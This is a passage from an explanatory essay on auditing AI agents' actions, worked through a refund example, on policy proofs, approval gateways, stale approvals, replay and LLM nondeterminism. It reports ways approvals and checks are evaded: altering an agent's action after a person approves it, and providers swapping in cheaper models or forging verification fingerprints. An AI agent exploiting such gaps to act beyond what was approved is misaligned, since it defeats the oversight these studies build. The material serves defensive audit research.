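Refusals are harder to explain than approvals. If the agent presents no valid proof, the rules may forbid the refund, or the agent may have failed to find a proof that exists. Vaughan and colleagues suggest logging failed attempts, but these don't show that the refusal was right. Kroll's scheme, however, can prove a "deny" as readily as an "allow".

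Vaughan and colleagues had not finished implementing their language and did not know how large proofs would become in practice. The follow-up *AURA*, by Jia, Vaughan and colleagues, added a prototype and computer-checked proofs that the language's rules are sound.

### What each method reveals and costs

The best current figures for proving a policy decision come from *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026). The system is designed to let simple industrial devices, such as relays in an electrical substation, enforce complicated access policies. The person requesting access evaluates the policy on an ordinary computer and sends the device a proof of the result. The prototype translates XACML policies into programs and passed 323 of 389 standard test cases.

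Producing a proof took about 28 seconds for most policies on a desktop computer, down from about 20 minutes before Wei and colleagues optimised the software. Checking one took tens of milliseconds. Most of the 28 seconds went into verifying the signature on the requester's identity token, and they estimate that a specialised method for this step could reduce the total to about 7 seconds. But their design requires only that proofs be short and impossible to fake. A company that also needs to hide the inputs would have to make sure its software does so, which might take extra computation.

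The reason to use these proofs is to keep inputs or rules secret, since they are slow to produce. At 28 seconds each, proving a million refund decisions would take one desktop almost 11 months, while Fatmi's decision point would make a million decisions in a little over two hours. Checking a million proofs at 30 milliseconds each would take about eight hours, so for a rule as simple as version 12, even checking a proof may take longer than rerunning the decision. The comparison is rough because the machines and tasks differ.

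Open reruns can take even less computation when many requests follow the same path through a program. In *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017) grouped such requests and ran their shared steps only once. Their auditor checked several web applications 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than by rerunning each request separately, and recording the necessary information added less than 10 percent to the server's work. The auditor needed an accurate outside record of all requests and responses and a copy of the server's stored data.

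| Method | What the auditor sees | What the auditor must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rerun | Rule, facts and verdict | The saved inputs and the record of which rule was in force | About 8 milliseconds per action in Fatmi's benchmark |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitments, the proof and any verdict the company opens | The cryptography and the proof software | About 28 seconds to prove and tens of milliseconds to check (Wei and colleagues) |
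| Attested hardware | Fingerprints, the output and the processor's report | The chip's manufacturer and built-in software, the checking service and the keeper of the approved list | Bicakci gives no measurements and advises agencies to test their own systems |
| Stored logical proof | Rules, signed statements and each step of the reasoning | The kernel, the proof checker and the signatures | Vaughan and colleagues give no measurements |

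If the company can show its records to an auditor bound by confidentiality, an open rerun is probably the best choice for refunds. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when customers or the public want to check decisions themselves. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand. The company could publish a commitment for every refund, which takes very little computation, and generate a proof, which takes 28 seconds, only when someone disputes a decision. It would have to keep the contents and random values of all the commitments, and until it produced a proof, nobody could tell whether a given commitment contained anything valid. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe a system that proves a random sample of a model's answers and links the rest in a hash chain. For refunds, this would give outsiders a statistical reason to trust unchallenged decisions.

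## What a successful reproduction leaves unproved

Suppose an auditor reruns the decision on order 7316, using the original program and an unaltered record, and gets "allow", as recorded. The match shows that version 12 returns "allow" for a refund of 450 dollars on an order placed on 12 May, decided on 2 June, with the fraud flag set to false. The company may still have paid money it should have kept. The flag may have been wrong, another policy may have applied, the payment may have differed from the decision, or the customer may have asked for something else.

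### A fraud flag that arrived too late

Suppose the fraud team flagged the customer at 14:30:06 on 2 June, two minutes before the decision. The decision point reads flags from its own copy of the fraud team's data, which the company refreshes every five minutes. At 14:32:06 the copy still held "false", so the decision point used and saved that value. Every rerun will return "allow", even though the customer had been flagged and the refund therefore broke version 12.

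To find the error, the auditor has to compare the saved flag with the fraud team's history of when it set flags. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, where they present a design for a controller that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. A decision can be wrong because a fact has not yet reached the controller's log, even when all the design's guarantees hold. They write that a decision can be "reproducibly wrong" if software misreads an amount in a document.

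One remedy is to get a signed statement of each fact from the organisation responsible for it. Salfeld-Nebgen takes this idea from institutions that control what professionals do without monitoring how they think. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different authority.

In the software version, the agent cannot carry out a governed action itself. It declares the action to a hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the facts it requires. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from its source. The signature covers the fact, the source's name, the identifier and an expiry time. The hub applies the policy only after checking the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and confirming that no statement is missing.

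For the refund, the fraud team's service would sign a statement that the customer had no flag. The agent couldn't invent this statement or reuse it for another refund. The expiry time also limits the problem with withdrawn statements in Kuri's design, because a statement signed on Monday could expire long before Wednesday.

But the signature proves only that the service signed the statement. If the service relied on an outdated copy, or someone stole its key, the hub would receive a false statement with a valid signature. A statement can also become false before it expires. Suppose the service truthfully signed "no flag" at 14:30:00, valid for five minutes, and the fraud team set a flag six seconds later. The hub would still accept the statement at 14:32:06. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends short validity periods for facts that can change abruptly, or another check immediately before the action.

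The signature does help the auditor identify who supplied the wrong flag and for which request. If the flag were unsigned, the fraud team and the decision point's operators could each blame the other.

### Which policy was in force

In the earlier example, a rerun exposed the unlogged return to version 11 because the two versions gave different verdicts on a 41-day-old order. Order 7316 was 21 days old, so both versions would have allowed the refund, and a match cannot show which one ran. A matching rerun can also miss a more expensive mistake. Suppose the company replaced version 12 on 1 June with version 13, which limits refunds to 400 dollars, but one server kept running version 12. The record would correctly name version 12 and the rerun would match, but the refund would have broken the policy in force on 2 June.

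*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes records that could expose this. Each action takes place under a "contract", a document that fixes who is acting, what they may do, which policy applies, and when the contract starts and ends. A registry stores every contract under its own fingerprint, and a separate log records withdrawals. A contract was in force at a given moment if that moment falls between its start and end and the log shows no earlier withdrawal, so withdrawing a contract does not invalidate actions already taken under it.

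The decision point signs each verdict together with the contract's fingerprint, and a recorder adds the time. If the company had withdrawn version 12's contract on 1 June, the auditor would see that the refund relied on a contract no longer in force. However, the signed verdict shows only which contract the decision point named, and a faulty program could load version 11's text but sign version 12's fingerprint. Attested hardware could rule this out if its measurement included the policy.

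Sometimes the company's rules don't determine which version applies. Suppose version 13 covers only orders placed from 1 June, while version 12 covers only decisions made before that date. An order placed on 12 May and decided on 2 June falls under neither. The auditor can rerun the decision under both versions, but neither result shows what the company should have done. Bhadane and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, and their controller pauses the action until someone resolves the problem.

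The right version of the policy may also contain a mistake. Suppose the finance director set a limit of 50 dollars for unsupervised refunds, and an employee typed 500 when writing version 12. The registry correctly shows that version 12 was in force, and the rerun repeats the mistake. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that a contract permitting harmful actions would pass all their checks. To discover the mistake, someone has to compare the policy with the director's original decision, perhaps recorded in an email or meeting minutes.

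### Tying the payment to the approval

Suppose the decision point allowed 450 dollars and the payment service sent 4,500. The rerun still matches, because it covers only the decision. Similar failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover what the agent actually did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed, such as when someone had rewritten an approved script.

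According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the agent framework LangChain are designed to tie approvals to a tool in general rather than to the literal command. If a record shows only that a manager approved the refund tool, an auditor cannot tell whether the manager agreed to refund 450 dollars or 4,500.

European payment rules deal with the same problem. When a customer authorises a remote payment, the code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this principle to agents in a test system called ASU. A gateway that the agent cannot control works as follows:

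1. It converts the proposed call to a standard form and stores it.
2. It shows a person a description generated from the stored call, with the agent's own explanation marked as untrusted.
3. The person's phone signs a value that contains the call's fingerprint.
4. The gateway executes the stored call, once.

If the agent requests a refund of 4,500 dollars after the person has approved 450, the fingerprints differ and the gateway rejects the request. An auditor can later use the signature to confirm that the approval for this exact refund came from the person's phone. The internet draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a similar receipt, which an outsider could check offline. Under its rules, whoever initiates an action cannot also approve it.

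The conversion to a standard form matters because agents seldom repeat a request word for word. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared 1,133 calls made by models against the exact calls the researchers had specified for the same tools. A strict comparison rejected 477 of them. Of these, 357 differed only in how the model had written the request, 59 had a changed value, and 17 had a changed target, according to an automated classification. A human check found some errors in it. A gateway that compared raw text would therefore refuse many harmless requests.

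In scripted tests, Kodathala and colleagues tried changing or reusing an action after approval. Four such attacks succeeded every time when approvals were not tied to the exact call, and never succeeded against ASU. They also examined ten existing agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and pauses them for approval. Of the eight in which they could measure how well approvals were tied to actions, three passed, one passed partly, and four allowed someone to change what the agent would do after a person had approved it. By their reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

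A signed approval also doesn't prove that the approver understood the action. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. When the models saw only the agent's own description, they refused 30 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 98 percent when they saw ASU's description. With ASU's description, they also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The researchers didn't test human approvers, who may read the descriptions less carefully.

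### Facts that change before the payment

An approval that was correct when given can be out of date by the time of payment. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may approve insurance claims below 5,000 dollars without senior review. It approves a claim for 4,800 dollars, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at 7,200 dollars. Rerunning the approval with the original estimate correctly returns "allow", but the auditor needs to know whether that approval was still valid at the time of payment.

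Their controller therefore keeps the approval separate from the permission to act on it. It records every fact and rule version that the decision used. If any of these changes, the permission lapses and the controller decides again. Changing the estimate back to 4,800 would not restore the old permission. The payment software must check the permission immediately before making the payment, and the system must not accept new facts between the check and the payment.

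Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 cases they had written themselves, comparing it with a system that checked each action only once. Fifteen approvals became invalid after they were given. The controller identified all 15, stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. In that case, the facts had changed after the controller sent the action but before it was complete.

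| Result | Single check | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that took effect although the final facts ruled them out | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Clean cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The researchers point out that they wrote both the rules and the cases, and that they deliberately chose a comparison system that could not check again. A system that reran the current policy just before each payment could have caught many of the same changes. The test therefore shows that the controller follows its specification, but not how many losses it would prevent in a real company. For an auditor, the controller's main advantage over such a rerun is that it records which approval the payment relied on and whether that approval had lapsed.

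A company also has to decide which changes should stop a payment. A new phone number in the customer's record shouldn't stop a refund, but a new fraud flag should. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this choice on 16 kinds of database operation, making harmless or harmful changes just before the system acted. One guard blocked an action whenever the relevant record had a new version number, and it blocked 80 percent of actions after harmless changes. Another guard checked the action's conditions. It blocked no actions after harmless changes and stopped every unsafe action that its conditions covered. But it missed all five additional hazards outside those conditions, because it checks only the conditions that someone has written.

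The check and the action also have to be a single step. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5 percent of decisions produced unsafe writes, the same share as with no check. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows the problem in a live agent system. One session waited for approval to write to a file while another saved a newer version. The software confirmed the user, the file and the type of operation, and nobody had withdrawn the first session's approval, so the software overwrote the newer version.

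An action may lack a valid approval even when every fact checked is current. Consider a refund example adapted from Santos-Grueiro. A manager approves a refund when the order record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and a second manager approves that version but later withdraws the approval. The first approval is still live and version 8 is current, so separate checks of these two facts both succeed, even though the only live approval is for version 7.

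If the saved inputs contain only "approval live" and "order record current", a rerun will repeat the mistake of combining one manager's approval with another manager's version of the order. Santos-Grueiro's solution is to label every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to.

### A request that meant something else

A request reaches the rule only after something has put it into standard form. Fatmi uses an ordinary program for this, but turning a customer's message into a refund request often takes a language model. Suppose order 7316 consisted of a coffee machine for 405 dollars and a kettle for 45. The customer wrote that the kettle was broken and asked for a refund for it, but the model turned this into a request to refund the whole order. The decision point received "refund 450 USD, order 7316", and every condition in version 12 held. The payment and the rerun both match the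 decision, but the customer received ten times the amount requested.

*From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in a system that answers questions about company data. A language model interprets the question, and a prewritten program calculates the answer. In one example, the system is asked how many temperature problems of a certain kind occurred last week and answers 17, but "last week" could mean the previous calendar week or the past seven days. The paper proves that once the system has settled on a meaning, the same data and program always produce the same answer and supporting records. This guarantee does not cover the model's choice of meaning.

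In their test, the system produced the correct answer and evidence in all 55 runs that began with a question in ordinary language. These runs covered only eleven questions, repeated five times each, so the result is limited evidence of how often models misunderstand requests in general. The researchers also had models write their own database queries. In five runs, a model's query correctly returned 17 on the data it could see. But when there were no matching records, the query returned no row, and it also labelled its evidence incorrectly. Rerunning it on the original data would have returned 17 every time, which illustrates Bray and colleagues' point that "repeatability and correctness are different properties."

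A company can catch some misunderstandings by keeping its own record of what the user requested. In a design by Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution*, the model must state what its action will do in fixed fields, such as the tool, the target and the amount. The server doesn't trust this statement. It compares it with the actual call and with a separate record of what the request permits. For amounts, the test is:

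$$\text{amount in the call} \le \text{amount the model states} \le \text{amount the request permits}$$

For the kettle, this becomes 450 ≤ 450 ≤ 45, which is false, so the server refuses the refund. The model's statement can lead to a refusal or a review, but it can never make the other controls less strict.

Zhu and Wang tried the design on 136 scenarios they had written, and it refused all 96 that contained a clear contradiction. The same rules determined both the software's behaviour and the expected answers, so the result mainly shows that they implemented the rules correctly. They also assume that the server's record of the request is right. If a model created that record and also misread the kettle as the whole order, all three amounts would be 450 and the refund would pass.

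In that case, the auditor can find the mistake most directly by going back to the logs and reading the customer's message, so the company needs to keep that message.

### What the replay theorem assumes

Rhodes and Kang state conditions under which a replay must succeed. They describe a run with three objects. $C$ is the contract, $T$ is the signed and ordered record of events, and $R$ is everything else needed for a replay, such as program versions, random numbers and replies from outside services. They prove that replaying $C$, $T$ and $R$ gives the same final result and the same lasting changes as the original run if the record passes a set of validity checks, the program is deterministic, and every step declares all the inputs it uses.

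The proof proceeds one step at a time. The replay starts from the same state as the original run. If the program is deterministic and the first step receives the same inputs, it produces the same next state. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

Rhodes and Kang divide what a step depends on into three classes:

- **Pure deterministic dependencies** need only a rerun. Comparing 450 with 500 is an example.
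- **Dependencies with a saved copy** include a reply from the fraud service that the company recorded at the time.
- **Uncaptured dependencies that can change** fall outside the guarantee. A reply from the fraud service belongs here if nobody saved it.

The validity checks cannot find an input that nobody declared. In one constructed example, a step reads a hidden value, the record passes every check, and the replay gives a different result. An auditor would notice that mismatch. But if the hidden value happened to be the same during the replay, the results would match and the auditor would not detect the missing input.

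For their broader guarantee, which covers attempts to pass off a bad record as valid, Rhodes and Kang list seven assumptions. Each of them could fail in the refund case:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the decision point's or recorder's signature | An intruder forges a record with the fraud flag set to false |
| Nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint | An insider replaces version 12 with another text that has the same fingerprint |
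| There is one official decision record, and the decision point's signing key is secure | Someone with the key signs "version 12" for a decision made under version 11 |
| The recorder is secure and numbers its entries in order | Someone who controls it records 450 dollars for a payment of 4,500 |
| The recorder seals an entry for every lasting change before it takes effect | A payment of 4,500 dollars goes out without an entry |
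| Every step declares all its inputs | An undeclared setting makes the program use version 11 |
| The recorder's clock never runs backwards | A payment made after its approval expired gets an earlier time |

The late fraud flag, the mistyped limit and the misread request about the kettle violate none of these assumptions. In each case, the company could have a complete, correctly signed record of the wrong flag, limit or request. The theorem would still hold, and the replay would return "allow". The theorem guarantees only that the replay will match the original decision, which may itself have been wrong.

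Rhodes and Kang also express the broader guarantee as a limit on an attacker's chance of success:

$$\text{chance of success} \le \text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The "negligible" term is the chance that someone breaks the signatures or fingerprints. The other terms are the chances of an unrecorded change, an undeclared input and a clock error. These depend on how well a company manages its passwords, software and clocks, so better cryptography would not reduce them. If the company cannot estimate them, an auditor can use the formula to identify which risks to investigate, but not to calculate how large they are.

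Rhodes and Kang's prototype rejected every faulty record in 10,000 trials with altered records and another 10,000 with actions that had bypassed the decision point. It accepted all the unaltered records. They explain that the rejections follow directly from the design, so the trials confirm that the checks work but do not measure the three remaining risks.

### Why reproduction needs complete records

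A reproduction relies partly on what the log doesn't contain. The auditor concludes that version 12 was in force because the log shows no withdrawal, that the approval was live because it shows no cancellation, and that the company paid once because it shows no second payment. As in Zhao's States C and D, these conclusions hold only if the log is complete, even when the question is about a single refund. A claim about every refund in March also needs complete records, since the auditor can rerun only the decisions that the company saved.

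Rhodes and Kang rely on restricting who can make payments to keep the log complete. Only one component may hold the payment password, and it must receive a signed acknowledgment from the recorder before it pays. If no other password works and the recorder's signing key is secure, every payment will have an entry. Rerunning decisions cannot confirm either condition.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) draws a similar distinction in a study of small neural networks trained by trial and error. Liu's software saved each network's actions and repeated them in the same simulated environment to check the record. Liu argues that this replay verifies the record but cannot show that the recorder was honest or why the network chose an action.

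### The argument for reproducing decisions anyway

Rhodes and Kang say that with their system, auditors would replay decisions deterministically instead of interpreting logs. A defender of this approach can accept all of the failures above and still argue that reproduction leaves much less to dispute. With only a log line, the finance department and the refund team could disagree about the order's age, how the program counted days and how it combined the rules. Once they have rerun the decision, they can agree on what version 12 returns for the saved values. They can still disagree about whether those values were true, whether version 12 applied, and whether the request and payment were right.

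Others can check each of these points. The fraud team knows when it set the flag, the registry shows when the company withdrew a policy, the payment service records how much it sent, and the customer knows what the message meant. Bray and colleagues similarly argue that determinism in data analysis cannot correct a wrong meaning, incomplete data or a bad policy, but lets others inspect and repeat the analysis.

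This reply is convincing when the disputed fact is in the record and someone else has independent evidence of it, but weaker when nobody thought to record the relevant fact. In the earlier example of a refund split into three payments, everyone could agree on the inputs, the rule and the amounts and still miss the split.

A perfect match may also lead people to stop investigating too early. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified record can increase an operator's confidence even when the underlying facts are wrong, and recommend labelling what the system verified and what remains uncertain. For order 7316, the label could show that version 12 returned "allow" on the saved values, but that nobody had compared the fraud flag with the fraud team's history. The finance department would then know to request that history, and would find that the flag was set at 14:30:06.

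## Rerunning the language model that proposed or approved the action

An auditor could give the customer's message about the kettle to the language model again and see whether the model still requests a 450-dollar refund. The result might help explain the mistake, but it would not change whether version 12 permitted the refund.

### Proposing a refund and approving one

For order 7316, the model only proposed the refund and a fixed rule allowed it, so the auditor can reproduce the permission without the model. Fatmi leaves the agent's reasoning out of a replay because that reasoning is "probabilistic, opaque, and unstable across time". *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a formal theory of how to control organisations of AI agents, also requires that a replay can rebuild each verdict under the stated policy, but doesn't require it to rebuild the model's hidden reasoning.

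Suppose, however, that version 14 adds an exception for late requests. When an order is more than 30 days old, a language model reads the customer's message and allows the refund if the customer had a good reason for the delay. Order 7402 is 41 days old. The customer wrote that she had been in hospital and that she would post a bad review if the company refused. The model returned "allow", and the company refunded 180 dollars.

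In this case the model is part of the rule. The model decides what counts as a "good reason", so the auditor has to rerun the model to rerun the decision. The assumption that the rule is deterministic then fails, unless the company has taken special measures.

The company could instead save the model's answer as a fact, as Fatmi does with a manager's approval. But this would leave the model's judgement unexamined, and that is the part someone is most likely to dispute.

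### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, an auditor can repeat the random draws only with the seed, the number the software used to generate them.

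Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a program computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

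The lab's researchers found that batching was the main cause of the differences. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. The verdict on order 7402 could therefore depend on how busy the server was when the customer's message arrived. Many engineers had blamed processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but when the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, they got exactly the same result each time.

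To measure the effect, the researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers can diverge further.

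The researchers then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

The other requests in a batch can also change what an agent does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) took 188 requests from a standard test of how models call tools. When they changed the other requests in the batch, the model produced a different tool call for two of the 188. They also found variation without any batching. On one type of graphics processor, a standard software library gave slightly different scores when a single request ran repeatedly. In one run, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the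 ranking of two tokens and changed the rest of the text. So although batching is a major cause of variation, controlling it may not be enough to reproduce the output.

### Making model runs repeatable

Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes give exactly the same scores when the server changes the batch, divides the prompt differently or reuses earlier work. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration of the two programs failed some comparisons of every kind. A different score doesn't always change the chosen token, so the text would differ less often than the scores did.

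Qin and colleagues built a server, Vosti, and used computer-checked proofs to show that, for a fixed model and set-up, its scores depend only on the text so far. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

How much determinism slows a model down depends on how much of the work has to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) reports that forcing a fixed order of addition made one matrix multiplication up to 36.2 times slower. The slowdown for a whole server is much smaller, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34 percent for SGLang. It also describes a system that generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable run and goes back if the two differ, so the slowdown falls mainly on the requests that need to be repeatable.

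Qi and colleagues likewise protect only selected requests. Their software keeps the size and layout of the batch fixed, so a protected request goes through the same arithmetic whatever the other requests contain. In one of their comparisons, this took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching. For a company that uses a model to approve late refunds, protecting only those approvals may be practical.

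These methods work only if the company also used them for the original decision, and if both runs use the same model, software and type of hardware. If the server ran in its ordinary mode in June, a deterministic rerun in December gives a repeatable answer, but that answer may differ from June's.

### Models and tools that change

The original model may no longer be available. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An auditor who repeated a request after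 the repair would have been testing a different system.

An agent's later steps also depend on what its tools return. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an attempt to replay 111 recorded runs of agents working on software problems. Only 80 replayed exactly, even though the researchers had decided in advance which harmless differences to ignore. In most of the other 31, a command had printed output that changes from run to run, such as a random token or the order of items in an unordered list. The median first mismatch came at step 26.

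The same difficulty arises when a refund agent calls the fraud service again during a rerun. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tool responses are fixed. In a controlled replay, the agent may make a call that it didn't make originally, so the auditor needs both the saved responses and a rule, set in advance, for handling calls they don't cover.

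### How often a model changes its verdict

The best evidence on models as approvers comes from models used to judge other models' work, usually by choosing the better of two answers. Ayyagari ran four such judges ten times on each item at temperature 0, with the reported model version unchanged throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5 percent on two standard sets of questions. The flips were concentrated in close cases, and the rate was about 40 percent on items where its verdict varied at all.

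The four judges' flip rates differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.13 percent on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5 and 10 percent. All four ran on one cloud platform, so part of the difference could come from how the platform served each model.

Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1, and on average 13.6 percent of verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan paired answers of similar quality and varied their order, so the rate is probably lower for clearer cases in a fixed order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

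*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports on choices between complying with a request and refusing it, which are closer to a refund decision. A single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the result of five runs 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1.

When a model is the judge, a rerun may contradict the log even if the record, the inputs and the program are all sound, whereas a mismatch with a fixed rule like version 12 proves that something is wrong with one of them. If the model allows order 7402's refund in 60 percent of runs, a single rerun will contradict a genuine "allow" 40 percent of the time.

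The auditor can learn more by running the model many times. If 48 of 50 runs return "allow", the recorded verdict was typical of the model. If no runs return "allow", the record looks suspicious, because even a model that allowed 10 percent of such requests would produce that result in only about one of every 200 sets of 50 runs. If about half the runs return "allow", the company has let chance decide whether this customer gets her money, even if every run follows the instructions.

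The company could reduce this problem by using a majority vote from the start. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. A vote makes the verdict easier to reproduce but doesn't correct a consistent error, so a model that consistently undervalues illness as an excuse would refuse the same customers in every vote.

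### Replaying recorded replies

An auditor can avoid the variation by not rerunning the model. If the company saved each reply from the model and each result from a tool, software can rerun the rest of the agent's program and supply the saved reply whenever the program calls the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that finds the right reply using a fingerprint of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages and the list of available tools. If the program sends a different request during the replay, its fingerprint doesn't match any saved reply.

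*Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee this kind of replay will work. The task, code and settings must stay the same. The program around the model must be deterministic, though the model itself doesn't have to be. The record must include every outside reply and scheduling decision that affected the program, and the replay must check each request before supplying the saved reply.

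*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) tested this with agrepl, a tool that records an agent's network traffic and replays it offline. In 250 replays of five workloads, the tool achieved perfect fidelity, and the median time per step fell by 98.3 percent because reading a saved reply is much faster than waiting for a model to write one. The perfect score indicates that agrepl captured what these programs needed, but it is not evidence that the model would give the same replies again.

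*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with five kinds of replay. Three only examine the saved record. One of these, named "exact", checks whether the run had the fixed settings that an exact rerun would need. A fourth kind, "mocked", reruns the program with saved replies. By default, it fails with an error if the program makes a call that has no saved reply or finishes without using all the saved replies. The fifth kind, still experimental, lets an auditor change a reply. None of the five guarantees that a hosted model will give the same reply again, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards running such a model again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

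The NovaFabric report presents no new replay experiments, but it measures how much time recording adds. Full recording added an average of 4.56 seconds to a run, regardless of the run's length, plus about half a millisecond for each recorded call. That delay is negligible for an agent that works for an hour but not for one that answers a customer in two seconds. By default, the agent keeps running if the recorder fails. At some settings, the recorder saves only fingerprints of certain tool results, which a replay cannot use.

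For the kettle request, a replay would give the program the model's saved reply, "refund 450 USD, order 7316", and the program would send the same request to the decision point. This would rule out a fault in the program that turned 45 into 450 after the model replied. No replay can show that the saved reply was genuine. To find out whether the model tends to misread such messages, the auditor has to run the model again.

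### Checking which model wrote an output

A company might claim that a large, carefully tested model approved order 7402's refund when the company had used a cheaper one. Running a model with less precise numbers, known as quantization, saves money and may go unnoticed. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that offered the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions had only a 61 to 72 percent match with a reference version in how they used tools.

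They propose checking outputs by recomputing them with some tolerance for rounding. The checker needs the prompt, the recorded output, the random seed and a trusted copy of the model. The software that picks each token adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T \cdot g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a random number fixed by the seed. The checker runs the model over the recorded text and calculates how far the recorded token, $t$, falls short of the winner:

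$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

If the checker would have picked the same token, the gap $\delta$ is zero. Rounding should produce only occasional small gaps, while a different model produces more or larger ones. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold from runs known to be genuine. Checking can be three to five times faster than generating the text because the checker doesn't have to work token by token.

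In tests on three open models, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. With 300 tokens of output, the method scored above 0.999 at distinguishing a heavily quantized model from the real one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Milder quantization typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider and the checker used different graphics processors, the method had trouble detecting the smallest changes to one of the models, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

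An approver that answers only "allow" or "deny" produces about one token per decision, so an auditor would have to combine hundreds of decisions. The auditor would probably need more than the tests suggest, because different models will often agree on a one-word verdict. The combined decisions would be evidence about which model the company was generally using. A single refund decision would be informative only if the gap were very large. For example, if the trusted copy strongly favored "deny" with the same seed, rounding would be unlikely to explain a recorded "allow".

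Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that needs far less text. The provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it runs, and the checker recomputes the fingerprint to see whether it matches. Two tokens were enough to detect heavy quantization. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run the real model over it and save the resulting fingerprints, which would match even though the model hadn't generated the text.

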